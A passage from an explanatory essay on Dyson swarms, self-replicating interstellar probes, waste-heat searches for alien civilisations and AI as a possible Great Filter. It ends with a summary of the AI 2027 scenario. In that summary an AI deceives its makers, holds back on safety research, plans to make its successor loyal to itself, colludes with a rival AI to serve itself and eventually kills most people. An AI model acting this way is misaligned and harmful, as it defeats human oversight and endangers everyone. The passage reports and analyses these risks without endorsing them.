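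At 1,000 K, Mercury's surface can radiate 4.2 × 10¹⁸ watts. If each joule of lifting work releases a tenth of a joule as heat, the operators can lift with ten times that power. Supplying Mercury's binding energy would then take about 1,300 years if the surface area stayed constant, but it shrinks as the planet does, so the job would take about 2,200 years. The next table allows for this shrinkage.

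| Surface temperature | 0.1 J of heat per joule of lifting | 1 J of heat | 9 J of heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 2,200 years | 22,000 years | 200,000 years |
| 2,000 K | 140 years | 1,400 years | 12,500 years |
| 3,000 K | 28 years | 280 years | 2,500 years |
| 4,000 K | 9 years | 90 years | 780 years |

The last column applies if nine-tenths of the power turns into heat on Mercury, as it would if all the refining happened there. Refining in orbit would help, because factories in space can spread out and carry large radiators. The receivers and mass drivers would still have to work on the surface, and they would need to be about 90% efficient for the first column to apply. According to the blog post, the heat would add decades to millennia to the schedule if launching were 50% efficient.

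The post describes several ways around the problem. Pumping the heat into the planet's interior would fail because rock conducts heat slowly and the Sun's full output would melt the whole planet within hours. Covering the surface in tungsten would raise the operating temperature, but the receivers would probably fail first. A more promising idea is to toss material a few hundred metres up for a passing satellite to catch. The collision would heat the satellite, which could cool far from the planet. The post does not establish whether the satellite would survive the impact.

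Another objection is that the plan breaks the second law of thermodynamics. No arrangement of mirrors and lenses can make sunlight more intense than it is at the Sun's surface. If one could, it would heat an object above the Sun's own temperature for free, and an engine running between the two would be a perpetual motion machine. Mirrors could therefore deliver at most about 4.7 × 10²¹ watts to Mercury, which would make it as hot as the Sun's surface. That is 200 times less than the plan needs. (The critic who raised this put the gap at a factor of a billion, but he had the Sun about half a million times wider than Mercury, and the true ratio is 285.)

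Sandberg replied that the collectors would convert sunlight into electricity, rather than heat Mercury with mirrors, and perhaps send the power as microwaves to antennas on the planet. This answers the objection, because electricity can heat things to any temperature. An arc welder running on solar panels can get hotter than the Sun's surface, since the panels shed most of the energy they absorb as low-temperature heat. But the antennas could still melt. Sandberg accepted that removing waste heat is difficult and could slow any mining concentrated in one place. He now prefers to spread the work among the asteroids.

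### Leaving the planets where they are

Sandberg has also concluded that much lighter collectors would make Mercury unnecessary. Sunlight pushes on whatever it hits, and both this push and the Sun's gravity weaken with the square of the distance. A sheet light enough for the two forces to balance at one distance will therefore hover at any distance. Wright puts the limit at about 0.8 grams per square metre, comparable to the thinnest gold leaf.

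| Type of collector | Mass per square metre | Mass needed to surround the Sun at Mercury's distance |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and Sandberg's allowance | 3.92 kg | half of Mercury |
| Iron film a thousandth of a millimetre thick, without struts | 7.9 g | a third of Ceres, the largest asteroid |
| Foil that hovers on sunlight | 0.8 g | 4% of Ceres |

A foil sheet weighing 0.8 grams per square metre has no mass to spare for generators, transmitters or steering. In *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable*, McInnes (2026) shows that a swarm of hovering reflectors is normally unstable, so small disturbances grow unless something corrects them. He finds that a sufficiently dense cloud of reflectors could in principle stabilise itself, but that a single enormous disc could do so only if most of its mass were in a supporting ring around the edge. His model assumes perfect mirrors, which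 real power collectors would not be.

Even with heavier film, the heat problem would be much smaller. A full swarm of iron film would need a thousandth of Mercury's mass, which miners could get by removing the top 800 metres. If they kept the surface at 1,000 K and launched at 90% efficiency, lifting it would take about two years instead of 2,200. Struts and engines might increase both the mass and the lifting time tenfold, but most of the planet would remain.

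*The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) describes a heavier design, a partial sphere of silicon solar cells at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. It would cover 22% of a full sphere, according to pv magazine, and supply 4% of the Sun's output as electricity. Because the sphere is so large and the cells are about as thick as ordinary ones, it would need 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, 40% of Mercury's mass.

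Reaching Type I would take far less. About 3.3 million square kilometres of collectors, an area the size of India, would deliver 10¹⁶ watts at Mercury's distance from the Sun. Even if the collectors weighed 3.92 kilograms per square metre and half of the raw material were wasted, the builders would need only 26 billion tonnes. They could get that from one asteroid about three kilometres across, or from the Moon, though lifting it off the Moon would take about as much energy as humanity uses in six weeks. Mercury receives 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, so panels on its surface could in principle exceed Type I without anyone launching a collector, if they could withstand daytime temperatures above 400 °C.

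*Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) proposes a still more modest project, with simple mirrors in space and the complicated equipment on or near Mars and the Earth, where people could upgrade it. Construction would take about fifty years and become mostly self-reliant after the first decade or so. The published version, *Review and viability of a Dyson Swarm as a form of Dyson*, estimates that the swarm would supply 18.35 terawatts, roughly what humanity used in 2019. The Mercury plan would take a similar time but supply about seven trillion times as much power, mainly because it assumes decades of unchecked exponential growth.

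### Machinery that no one tends

The Mercury plan would be impossible with human workers. If each collector covered one square kilometre, there would be 42 quadrillion of them, or about five million for every person alive. People could not inspect or repair that many. They also could not steer equipment on Mercury from the Earth, because a radio signal takes between five and twelve minutes each way. The machines would have to find ore, diagnose their own faults, make spare parts and keep the collectors from colliding for decades.

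In their plan to dismantle Mercury, Armstrong and Sandberg assume that humans will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, including self-copying and intelligence, and that any task a person can perform can be automated. In support, they cite NASA's 1980 design for a self-replicating factory on the Moon. In *How to Build a Dyson Swarm*, Armstrong says that taking a planet apart is like taking an asteroid apart "again, and again, and again". This is a fair argument that size alone is no barrier, but mistakes would be repeated too, and a design flaw that appeared only after ten years could by then be present in every machine on the planet.

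The two assumptions also leave the starting date open. Armstrong and Sandberg thought AI and self-replicating machines plausible "over the next few millennia", and the 31 years begin only once such machines exist. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) puts fully robotic factories so far in the future that a civilisation might have a Dyson sphere before it could build such a factory, and proposes human-guided factories until then. Rapid advances in AI since 2021 have weakened the case for such a long wait, but no one has yet demonstrated a factory that can copy itself from raw rock, even on Earth.

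Even if people kept the decisions about goals and left only the work to machines, the plan would make it hard for them to supervise that work closely. In the last five years the industry would grow more than a hundredfold, and a committee that met once a month would find it about 9% larger each time. The AI systems would also have to keep running after construction, because a swarm of collectors in crowded orbits needs constant steering and could be wrecked if the AI steering it were switched off. Human owners who wanted to stop that AI would first have to build a replacement.

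### Who would hold the Sun

Armstrong and Sandberg need the project to launch probes to other galaxies, and they set the question of control aside by supposing that humanity shares a "burning desire" for it. They acknowledge that such single-mindedness is unlikely. In practice, the first company or government with working machines on Mercury would have a lead that others could hardly close. A rival that started five years later with the same technology would have less than a hundredth of the leader's collectors, and would soon have no planet left to mine.

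People on Earth would get little warning from the sky. When the last material left Mercury, working collectors would block less than 1% of the Sun's light, because the rest of the material would still be in the factories. Instruments would easily detect the dimming, but ordinary people would not notice it. The swarm would be complete within another five years. Anyone who wanted a say in how much sunlight reached the Earth would have to get it while the project still looked like mining.

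A complete swarm inside the Earth's orbit would block sunlight from reaching the Earth, but its waste heat would still warm the planet as infrared. If the swarm used all its energy locally, this heat would keep the Earth at an average of roughly 5 °C. If it sent a third of the energy out of the solar system, the average would be around −20 °C. Plants would die in either case, because they cannot grow on infrared.

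Moving the swarm outside the Earth's orbit would avoid blocking sunlight but would trap heat. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* reports that Peters found large spheres would warm the Earth by 140 °C. He chose his partial design because it would keep the warming below 3 °C, which is still about as much as many governments fear from greenhouse gases this century. He expects the Earth to need some temperature control.

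The builders could leave the Earth its sunlight and lose very little power. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, the light that reaches the Earth passes through a gap only about 860,000 kilometres wide. Hovering collectors could leave a clear band of that width all the way round the Sun and give up 0.7% of its power. Orbiting collectors would have to cross the band, but could turn edge-on as they did. The minimal concern for people that Bales describes would therefore be enough to keep their daylight. But 0.7% of the Sun's power is still more than two hundred million times the power of a Type I civilisation, so a system with open-ended goals would have a reason to take it.

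The beams also give the operators a more direct power over the Earth. The plan requires them to aim 10²⁴ watts at Mercury, which is smaller than the Earth. One ten-millionth of that power, aimed at the Earth, would nearly double the heat it absorbs. A microwave transmitter a few kilometres across could keep such a beam within the Earth's width. The same beam could instead supply all of humanity's energy at almost no cost, but relying on it would make people as dependent on the operators as fearing it would.

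Laws could require human or AI operators to keep a clear band, limit where beams point and share control of the transmitters. But as with SpaceX's lunar factories, people on Earth could not enforce those laws by cutting off supplies.

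## Sending self-copying probes to other stars, and the absence of anyone who has done so

Armstrong and Sandberg wanted the swarm of solar collectors to power the launch of probes. They calculate that about six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to send self-copying machines to hundreds of millions of galaxies. A Type II civilisation could then spread its machines, and the goals it had built into them, too far away for anyone to call them back. The calculation also makes it harder to explain why astronomers have found no sign of another civilisation doing this.

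### Thirty grams and six hours

Each probe would carry a replicator, a machine that could land on an asteroid, gather sunlight and raw material, and build copies of itself and anything else its makers had specified. Armstrong and Sandberg give it a mass of 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. Their example from nature is a one-gram acorn, which can grow into an oak that makes more acorns. They use an upper limit of 500 tonnes, from a cautious 1980 design that would take 500 years to copy itself.

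A fixed installation, such as an electromagnetic gun or a laser, would launch the probe, because a rocket wastes most of its fuel on pushing the rest of its fuel. The probe would still need a rocket to slow down at the other end. The relativistic rocket equation gives the mass it would have to start with:

v/c = tanh[(u/c) ln(m₀/m₁)]

Here v is the speed the probe must lose, u is the exhaust speed, c is the speed of light, and m₀ and m₁ are the masses before and after braking. For a fusion rocket, Armstrong and Sandberg put u at 8.4% of c. Stopping from 80% of c then requires a mass ratio m₀/m₁ of about 450,000, so a 30-gram replicator needs a probe of 14 tonnes, which they round up to 15.

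| Braking rocket | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Probe mass | Galaxies within reach | Sun's output needed | The same with a 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

Faster probes can reach more galaxies because the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Many galaxies that astronomers can see are already receding too quickly for anything launched now to catch them. A probe launched now at 80% of the speed of light could reach galaxies that are currently up to 7.6 billion light-years away.

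The six-hour figure is calculated from the fusion row. Sending two probes to each of 762 million galaxies, in case dust destroys one, takes 1.5 billion probes, each with 9 × 10²⁰ joules of kinetic energy. Their total kinetic energy is 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules, and a launcher that wastes half its power would need twice that. A swarm that turns a third of the Sun's light into usable power would supply the doubled amount in 21,600 seconds, or six hours.

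A Type I civilisation would need nearly nine million years to launch the whole fleet, but only two days' power to launch one of these probes. Journeys within the galaxy need far less energy. By the same formulas, a 30-gram replicator that travels at 10% of the speed of light and brakes with a fusion rocket would weigh 100 grams at launch. Launching it would take about as much energy as a large power station produces in a day.

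### Rockets, dust and a very long gun

Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about rocket efficiency and dust the weakest part of the design. Halving the assumed exhaust speed would square the mass ratio and raise the probe's mass from 15 tonnes to six million. The rocket must also consume its own structure as it brakes, so its fusion engine would have to keep working until it weighed only a few grams, whereas experimental fusion reactors weigh hundreds or thousands of tonnes. A magnetic sail, which would brake against the target galaxy's magnetic field, might avoid the problem, but Armstrong and Sandberg leave such methods out to keep their estimate conservative.

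Dust is dangerous because of the probe's speed. At 99% of the speed of light, a speck of 1.5 billionths of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade, which is the most they assume a probe can survive. They calculate how many probes must leave for one to be expected to arrive:

R = e^(dAρ)

In this formula, d is the distance, A is the probe's cross-section and ρ is the number of dangerous particles per unit volume. With a cross-section of one square centimetre, R is about 31 for probes travelling to the most distant galaxies at 99% of the speed of light, so the paper allows 40 probes per galaxy. For the slower fusion probes, R is below two.

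A cross-section of one square centimetre is plausible for a machine of a few grams but hardly for one of 15 tonnes, which at the density of water would have to be a rod 150 kilometres long. With a cross-section of one square metre, the formula gives roughly 3,000 dangerous collisions on the way to the farthest galaxies in the fusion case, so sending spares would be useless. It gives about one collision on the way to Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy. Without good shielding, the fusion plan would therefore work for the neighbouring galaxies but fail for most of the 762 million.

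The probes would also be difficult to launch. An electromagnetic gun that accelerated them at a million times the Earth's gravity would need a barrel six million kilometres long, sixteen times the distance to the Moon, to reach 80% of the speed of light. Lasers or particle beams could accelerate the probes without a barrel.

These problems weaken the six-hour claim more than they weaken the general conclusion. Even with 500-tonne replicators, the launches would need 11,400 years of the Sun's output, which is short compared with the journeys. A civilisation that gave up on distant galaxies and travelled at a tenth of the speed of light could still reach every star in the Milky Way.

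### Why a galaxy cannot fill up by doubling

Kardashev's Type III civilisation uses a hundred billion times as much power as his Type II. If energy use kept doubling every year, that step would take about 37 years. But in that time even light would reach only several hundred stars, most of them much dimmer than the Sun.

The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, and the Sun lies roughly 26,000 light-years from its centre. The far edge is therefore some 75,000 light-years away, and probes moving at 80% of the speed of light would take 94,000 years to reach it. Over that time, the 37 doublings would average 2,500 years each, however fast the factories at each star multiplied.

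The number of settled stars would double more quickly early on than later. While the settled region is a growing sphere, the number of stars in it rises with the cube of its radius, so the number doubles each time the radius grows by 26%. After 1,000 years of expansion, the next doubling would take 260 years. Once the region is wider than the thickness of the galaxy's thin disc, the number rises only with the square of the radius. After 10,000 years, the next doubling would take about 4,100 years.

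A galaxy is also too big to be run as one civilisation. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (2026) calculates that a Type III civilisation that radiated its waste heat at 3 degrees above absolute zero could perform 3.5 × 10⁵⁸ operations a second, but that light would take about 50,000 years to cross its radiator. Events in one part could therefore have almost no influence on decisions in another. Nobody could decide how the whole civilisation used its energy, even though its K value would be about 3.

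### The goals that leave with the probe

The same delay prevents anyone from supervising a probe. Someone who sent a question to a probe at Proxima Centauri, the nearest star, would wait eight and a half years for the answer. If the probe were at the centre of the galaxy, the wait would be 52,000 years.

People who regretted launching a probe could send a radio message after it, but the message would take a long time to catch up. If they sent it ten years after the launch, it would reach a probe moving at 80% of the speed of light 50 years after the launch. At 99%, that would rise to 1,000 years. The message would work only if the builders had made the probe obey such messages, and then anyone who stole the codes could redirect the probe too.

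*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) supposes that a civilisation could send out probes that each made two or three copies, and still keep the authority to shut any of them down. At a distance of 100 light-years, a shutdown order would take a century to arrive, and the senders would wait another century to learn whether it had worked. Their authority would depend entirely on the probes continuing to accept such orders. The probes would therefore spread the goals they had when they left.

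Engineers could protect those goals from random copying errors by having each replicator carry several copies of its instructions. Suppose the instructions run to 10¹⁵ bits, about as much data as Armstrong and Sandberg allow for the connections in a human brain, and one bit in a million is copied wrongly. A single copy would contain a billion errors. If the machine held seven copies and used the majority value for each bit, an error would survive only where at least four copies were wrong in the same place. The chance of any such error in the instructions would be about one in 30 million each time the machine reproduced. Stored as densely as DNA, the seven copies would weigh less than a hundredth of a milligram.

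Majority voting protects only against errors that strike the copies independently. If the designers specified the wrong goal, all seven copies would contain it, and the machines would carry it unchanged across the galaxy. Perfect copying also does not determine how a machine will apply its goals to things its makers never considered. A probe built to protect life might have to decide, thousands of years after launch, whether that covers microbes on the planet it planned to mine. A replicator that can learn and redesign its successors could also change its goals without any copying error.

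The number of generations affects how far goals can drift. The economist Robin Hanson argues that settlers who spread in short hops would evolve towards rapid expansion, because those who stopped to look after a place would fall behind the frontier. With hops of ten light-years, crossing the galaxy would take 10,000 generations. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes would fly straight to their targets, so two or three generations could reach nearly every star, leaving little opportunity for this kind of selection. The first launch would also matter more, since most of what followed would descend directly from it.

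Biological humans could travel to other stars, but would be a small part of the traffic. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a ship with human couples, life support and a factory would weigh thousands of tonnes. Sending 5,000 tonnes to a nearby star at a tenth of the speed of light, with a fusion rocket to brake, would use about 17 days of a Type I civilisation's power. The same energy could launch 170 million of the 30-gram replicators. Ivliev expects machines to go first, perhaps carrying genomes or embryos from which they could raise people on arrival. Those people would depend completely on the machines at the start of their lives.

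Armstrong and Sandberg doubt that a civilisation could agree to stay at home. Some groups would want to settle other galaxies, and others might want to escape their rulers, who could not catch them if they left fast enough. To get there first, the rulers might fill the universe with "police probes", even if they had no use for the territory.

### Looking for the heat

If expansion is so easy, its absence needs an explanation. This problem is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi. Vidal and colleagues point out that a civilisation travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could have crossed the galaxy 4,500 times since the Earth formed. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, probes launched from any of 2.6 million other galaxies two billion years ago, at half the speed of light, could also have reached the Milky Way by now.

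The most direct way to look for a civilisation that uses whole stars is by its waste heat. Starlight collectors at about 100 to 600 K would dim a galaxy's visible light and make it glow in the mid-infrared. The G-HAT survey (Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies) searched for this glow in data from WISE, a NASA space telescope that began mapping the whole sky in 2010. About 100,000 galaxies appear as more than points of light in the WISE data.

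Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III*, started with 202,851 sources that looked extended at a wavelength of 12 micrometres. They removed faulty detections, crowded regions of sky and objects with the colours of ordinary stars, then sorted images of the remaining 75,846 by eye. This left 30,808 genuine red sources, and they examined the 563 reddest in detail. No galaxy turned more than 85% of its starlight into mid-infrared heat. Fifty were bright enough for the figure to exceed 50%, including Arp 220, which is full of dust and new stars.

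A search of 100,000 galaxies found no civilisation using more than 85% of its galaxy's starlight, which implies, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about one galaxy in 33,000 contains one. But the search could have missed a civilisation using a quarter of its galaxy's starlight, mainly because dust also absorbs starlight and glows in the infrared.

A new analysis has greatly lowered the threshold, though for a much smaller sample. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, fitted models of the stars, dust and central black hole of 129 nearby galaxies to their brightness in 24 bands from the ultraviolet to the infrared. Ordinary dust also reddens the light of glowing gas, which helps to distinguish it from collectors around stars, since these need not do so. To test the method, they added simulated swarms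 of collectors to the data and found that they could detect one using 4–5% of the starlight in a galaxy that was forming few new stars. None of the 129 galaxies needed a swarm to explain its light. For those forming few new stars and without a dominant central black hole, the typical upper limit on the share of starlight a swarm could be using was below 0.3%.

Curtis and colleagues studied only 129 galaxies, so the strongest limit they can set is that fewer than 2.6% contain a civilisation using a quarter of the starlight. *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) covers about 20,000 galaxies and gives limits of 1.7–2.9% of the starlight. Curtis and colleagues object that these limits assume the brightness of a typical galaxy like the Milky Way and do not measure any individual galaxy. The method also excluded the dustiest galaxies, where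 a swarm would be easiest to miss.

Radio searches suggest that Type III civilisations are rare too. *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2025) concludes that at most one moderately large galaxy in a million contains broadcasters that powerful. None of these searches rules out a civilisation that uses many stars but little of its galaxy's light. The astronomer Brian Lacki pointed out in 2019 that most of a galaxy's light comes from its brightest stars, but dim stars are far more numerous and last much longer. A civilisation planning for the long term might prefer the dim ones.

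### Seven candidates and the galaxies behind them

Within the Milky Way, astronomers can look for swarms around single stars. In *Project Hephaistos*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) searched about five million stars within 1,000 light-years, using the Gaia satellite's visible-light measurements and two infrared surveys, one of them from WISE. They found seven small, dim stars with more infrared light than expected, as if collectors at 100–300 K were absorbing roughly a tenth of each star's output. Dust left over from the stars' formation could explain the excess if they were young, but they showed no sign of youth. Later work added three more candidates.

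Follow-up work has weakened the case that the Project Hephaistos candidates are Dyson spheres. WISE images are so blurred that a galaxy far behind a star can blend with it, and some galaxies have a central black hole surrounded by so much warm dust that they shine in the infrared and hardly at all in visible light. In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) checked whether the infrared light came from the position of each star. In *Project Hephaistos*, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) report on later, much sharper images of candidates D and E from the James Webb Space Telescope.

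| Candidate | Result by July 2026 |
|---|---|
| D, E | Webb images show a background galaxy next to each star |
| G | Radio observations show a background galaxy |
| B, C | Strong evidence of a background object |
| A | A nearby radio source suggests a background galaxy |
| F, H, J | Marginal evidence |
| I | No obvious sign of a background object |

Candidate D had passed the position test, so passing it is weak evidence that candidate I is real. In the Webb images, the background galaxies lie only about one arcsecond from stars D and E, too close for WISE to resolve. Star D provides only a tenth of the light at 10 micrometres, and the background galaxy the rest. A swarm would have been so close to its star that the two would have appeared as a single point in the Webb images.

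In 2024, Suazo and colleagues argued that chance alignments could explain only a few of their candidates. Zackrisson and colleagues trace the error to the number of stars used in the calculation. Suazo's team multiplied the chance of an alignment, about 1 in 80,000, by the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths, and got two or three. But some of those stars may have been detected only because a background galaxy made them look brighter. Multiplying by all five million stars gives about 60. That is an overestimate, because other checks would have rejected most of these galaxies, but it shows how easily a search for the strangest few stars in millions can turn up coincidences.

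Even a perfect search of five million stars would cover only one in 50,000 stars in the Milky Way. Hephaistos therefore provides little evidence about whether Dyson swarms exist elsewhere in the galaxy.

### Could AI be the reason for the silence?

Hanson introduced the term Great Filter for whatever prevents dead matter from becoming a civilisation that spreads across space. If the filter lies early, for example because life almost never begins, humanity has already passed it. If it lies late, something usually stops civilisations at about our stage or soon after.

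Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposes AI as a late filter. AI advances quickly because it depends mostly on data and computing, while settling other planets takes decades or centuries of heavy engineering. He expects most civilisations to develop superintelligent AI while they still live on one planet, where a single catastrophe could wipe them out. Rival groups might use AI in weapons and set off a nuclear war, or the AI might kill its makers, perhaps with an engineered virus, because it decides they use too much space and energy.

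Garrett puts the lifetime of a technical civilisation at 100 to 200 years, and uses the Drake equation to estimate how many exist in the galaxy at once:

N = R* · fp · ne · fl · fi · ft · L

The first three factors in the Drake equation are the rate at which stars form, the share of stars with planets, and the number of planets suitable for life around each of those stars. Their product is about 0.1 a year. The next three are the chances that life, intelligence and technology develop, and Garrett uses an optimistic 0.1 for their product. The number of civilisations in the galaxy now, N, is then 0.01 times their lifetime L in years. A lifetime of 100 to 200 years would give one or two civilisations, few enough for radio searches to have missed.

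This agreement with the evidence does not show that AI is responsible. Garrett mentions that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude lower for the three biological factors. If the product of those factors were one in a million, the galaxy would have a 90% chance of being empty even if civilisations lasted a million years, and no catastrophe would be needed to explain their absence.

The main objection is that an AI that killed its makers would still exist. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) quotes Nick Bostrom's conditions for a technology to be the filter: virtually all advanced civilisations must discover it, and the discovery must almost always lead to "existential disaster". To explain an empty sky, the disaster must also end the technology. An AI with factories and rockets could build swarms and probes better than its makers could, and its waste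 heat would look the same as theirs. Garrett writes that machines would be especially well suited to space and could spread through the galaxy. He takes their absence as further evidence of a filter, but it counts against the version in which AI kills its makers and survives.

AI could be the filter if it usually destroyed civilisation while it still depended on people to run its power stations and make its chips. A nuclear war at that stage would end both AI and civilisation. But the period between AI becoming dangerous and robots taking over heavy industry would be short, perhaps a few decades if Binder's growth rates are roughly right. Armstrong and Sandberg similarly argue that for extinction of any kind to be the filter, a disaster would have to strike reliably before the first probes left, in almost every civilisation across millions of galaxies, including those that developed the dangerous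 technologies late or carefully. They regard this as good news for humanity.

Garrett recommends spreading to other planets as protection, because a settlement on one planet might survive an AI disaster on another. That could help against a war or a virus, but much less against an AI that could build its own spacecraft.

Machines may survive but not expand. Sergei Popov, whose 2026 article Ivliev discusses, suggests that AI would see little point in expansion if it is mainly about prestige and romance. This explains the absence of probes only if every AI in every civilisation reaches the same conclusion. Ivliev replies that a few probes would take few resources and protect against disasters at home, and expects AI to expand quietly with small machines rather than great swarms. This view assumes only that machines have no use for most of the energy around them, which may not hold for a system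 with open-ended goals.

*SETI's blind spot* (2026) suggests that civilisations pass through the stage we can detect too quickly for us to notice. If their technology grows at a rate α, the detectable period is ln(K_max/K_min)/α, where K_min and K_max are the lowest and highest levels our instruments can detect. This period is about 100 years at 14% annual growth, and less than 20 years at 100% or more. The explanation is plausible for radio signals, which a civilisation may soon replace with something better. It is weaker for waste heat, because a civilisation that keeps using its star's energy must keep shedding the heat.

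### Too far away to see, or alone

Hanson and three colleagues proposed another explanation in 2021, known as the "grabby aliens" model. Grabby civilisations expand steadily, visibly change the regions they occupy and prevent new civilisations from arising there. The model's three parameters are how often such civilisations appear, how steeply that rate rises over time, and how fast they expand. Hanson and his colleagues estimate the steepness from the number of improbable steps in the history of life on Earth. They estimate the frequency by treating humanity's date of appearance as typical of civilisations that might become grabby. They infer the expansion speed from the fact that we see no grabby civilisations.

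They conclude that grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe and that we might meet one in 200 million to two billion years. We would not see them because they expand almost as fast as their light travels. If a civilisation a billion light-years away spread at 99% of the speed of light, the first light from its expansion would reach us only ten million years before its probes. At half the speed of light, we would have a billion years' notice, and we should already see many such civilisations.

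The model is meant to explain why humanity appeared so early. Many stars will burn for trillions of years, so most civilisations might be expected to arise much later than ours, unless earlier ones fill the available space. This argument assumes that long-lived dim stars are good places for life and that humanity is typical, and both assumptions are uncertain.

A simpler explanation may be that there is nobody else. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argue that the Fermi paradox comes largely from using single best guesses for numbers that nobody knows to within many orders of magnitude. If civilisations are equally likely to be common, with 1,000 in a typical galaxy, or so rare that there is only one per million galaxies, then the chance that our galaxy contains nobody else is about half. This is true even though the average is 500 per galaxy, which makes an empty sky look astonishing.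 The chance that we are alone in the galaxy rises once we have looked and found nothing.

Ivliev treats the lack of self-copying probes as evidence that no old civilisation with self-extending industry arose within reach of us. Around 1980, Hart and Tipler reached the stronger conclusion that we must be alone, because probes would otherwise have arrived. Vidal and colleagues answer that nobody has searched the solar system, or even the Earth, thoroughly enough to know whether any have. This objection also applies to Ivliev's argument, since a ten-kilogram probe of the kind Ivliev describes could sit on an asteroid unnoticed.

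### What an empty sky implies about AI risk

Different fates for civilisations would leave different evidence, but the evidence does not separate them by who is in charge.

| What usually happens to civilisations like ours | What we would see if they were common |
|---|---|
| They and their AI destroy each other | Nothing |
| AI replaces them and uses most of the starlight | Waste heat from whole galaxies |
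| They keep control of AI and use most of the starlight | Waste heat from whole galaxies |
| They, or their AI, stay small or spread quietly | Nothing |

Suppose each of the 100,000 galaxies in the 2015 survey had once produced a civilisation like ours, early enough to have spread by now. If one in a thousand of these civilisations had come to use more than 85% of its galaxy's light, the survey should have found about a hundred of them, but it found none. Either civilisations like ours are rare or almost none of them expands that far. This makes it unlikely that humanity is one of many civilisations with a good chance of reaching Type III, but it gives no reason to think that people are more likely to lose control of AI than to keep it.

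The emptiness of the Milky Way is weaker evidence that expanding civilisations are rare than the emptiness of other galaxies. If such a civilisation had filled our galaxy long ago, humanity would probably never have evolved. We should therefore expect to find that nobody has yet taken over our part of the universe, even if such takeovers are common.

Other discoveries would be more informative. Bostrom argues that finding life that arose independently on another planet would be bad news, because it would make an early filter less likely and a late one more likely. AI would then be one of several candidates for the late filter. A galaxy glowing with waste heat would be more encouraging, since it would show that a civilisation's technology can survive and spread.

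## AI, or a few people using it, seizing power during the build-up

The case that humanity could lose control of AI rests on argument and on how AI systems behave today, because we can't tell from seeing no sign of alien civilisations whether civilisations usually keep control of their AI. The most detailed account of how it might happen is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a scenario whose lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former researcher at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. It follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain almost month by month, then splits into two endings. In one, AI kills nearly everyone and builds rings of satellites around the Sun. In the other, people keep control of AI and settle the solar system, but a committee of ten to twenty people holds the real power.

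### Two endings from one vote

In the scenario, OpenBrain uses its AI mainly to speed up AI research. By September 2027 it is running 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4. Each copy is better at AI research than any human and thinks roughly 50 times as fast as a human. The company makes a year's worth of progress in algorithms every week.

OpenBrain wants its systems to be honest and obey the law, but most of their training rewards them for completing difficult tasks. The company can check honesty only on questions with clear answers, so on other questions a convincing falsehood scores as well as the truth. Agent-4 comes to value research, knowledge and influence, and treats its makers' rules as a nuisance. It secretly plans to make its successor loyal to itself.

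An older AI system finds signs that Agent-4 is holding back on safety research, and tools that monitor Agent-4's internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover. None of this is conclusive. OpenBrain's safety researchers want to stop using Agent-4, but a Chinese rival is only two months behind. A committee of company executives and government officials decides whether to stop by a vote of six to four, and the ending depends on which side wins.

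In the race ending, the committee keeps Agent-4 running. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to senior American officials, and by the end of 2027 people have probably lost their last chance to control their own future. In 2028 Agent-5 convinces the American armed forces that China is building terrifying weapons, while Chinese AI tells Beijing the same about the United States. Both countries open special economic zones, where AI plans the factories and directs human workers through their phones. By the end of the year, the zones are making a million robots a month.

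In 2029 the American and Chinese systems, both of which have goals their makers did not intend, negotiate a peace treaty. Both governments replace their AI with a successor that the two systems designed together. The governments believe it will serve all of humanity, but it serves the two systems. Most people now live in luxury without doing any useful work. They know the machines could overpower them, but trust the machines a little more every week that nothing happens. In mid-2030, when people have become an obstacle to further expansion, the AI kills almost all of them with biological weapons. By 2035 it has launched trillions of tons of planetary material to build satellites that orbit the Sun.

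In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, brings in outside researchers, and shuts Agent-4 down once they catch it lying. The researchers then build a weaker system that reasons in plain English, so they can read what it is planning. They use it to develop more capable systems that do follow instructions. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the US government makes the company's American competitors sell it most of their computing power, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing from 20% to 50%.

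Robots arrive at least as early as in the race ending, with production on course to reach a million a month by mid-2028. In July 2028, the American AI and its Chinese counterpart secretly agree to divide up space. The American system gets most of the resources, and the Chinese system, whose goals do not include China's interests, gets the rest. The White House knows about the deal, but China's leaders do not. Around 2030, a bloodless coup assisted by drones overthrows the Chinese government. Countries join a world government that the United States clearly controls, and people begin to settle the solar system.

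### How fast the machines climb

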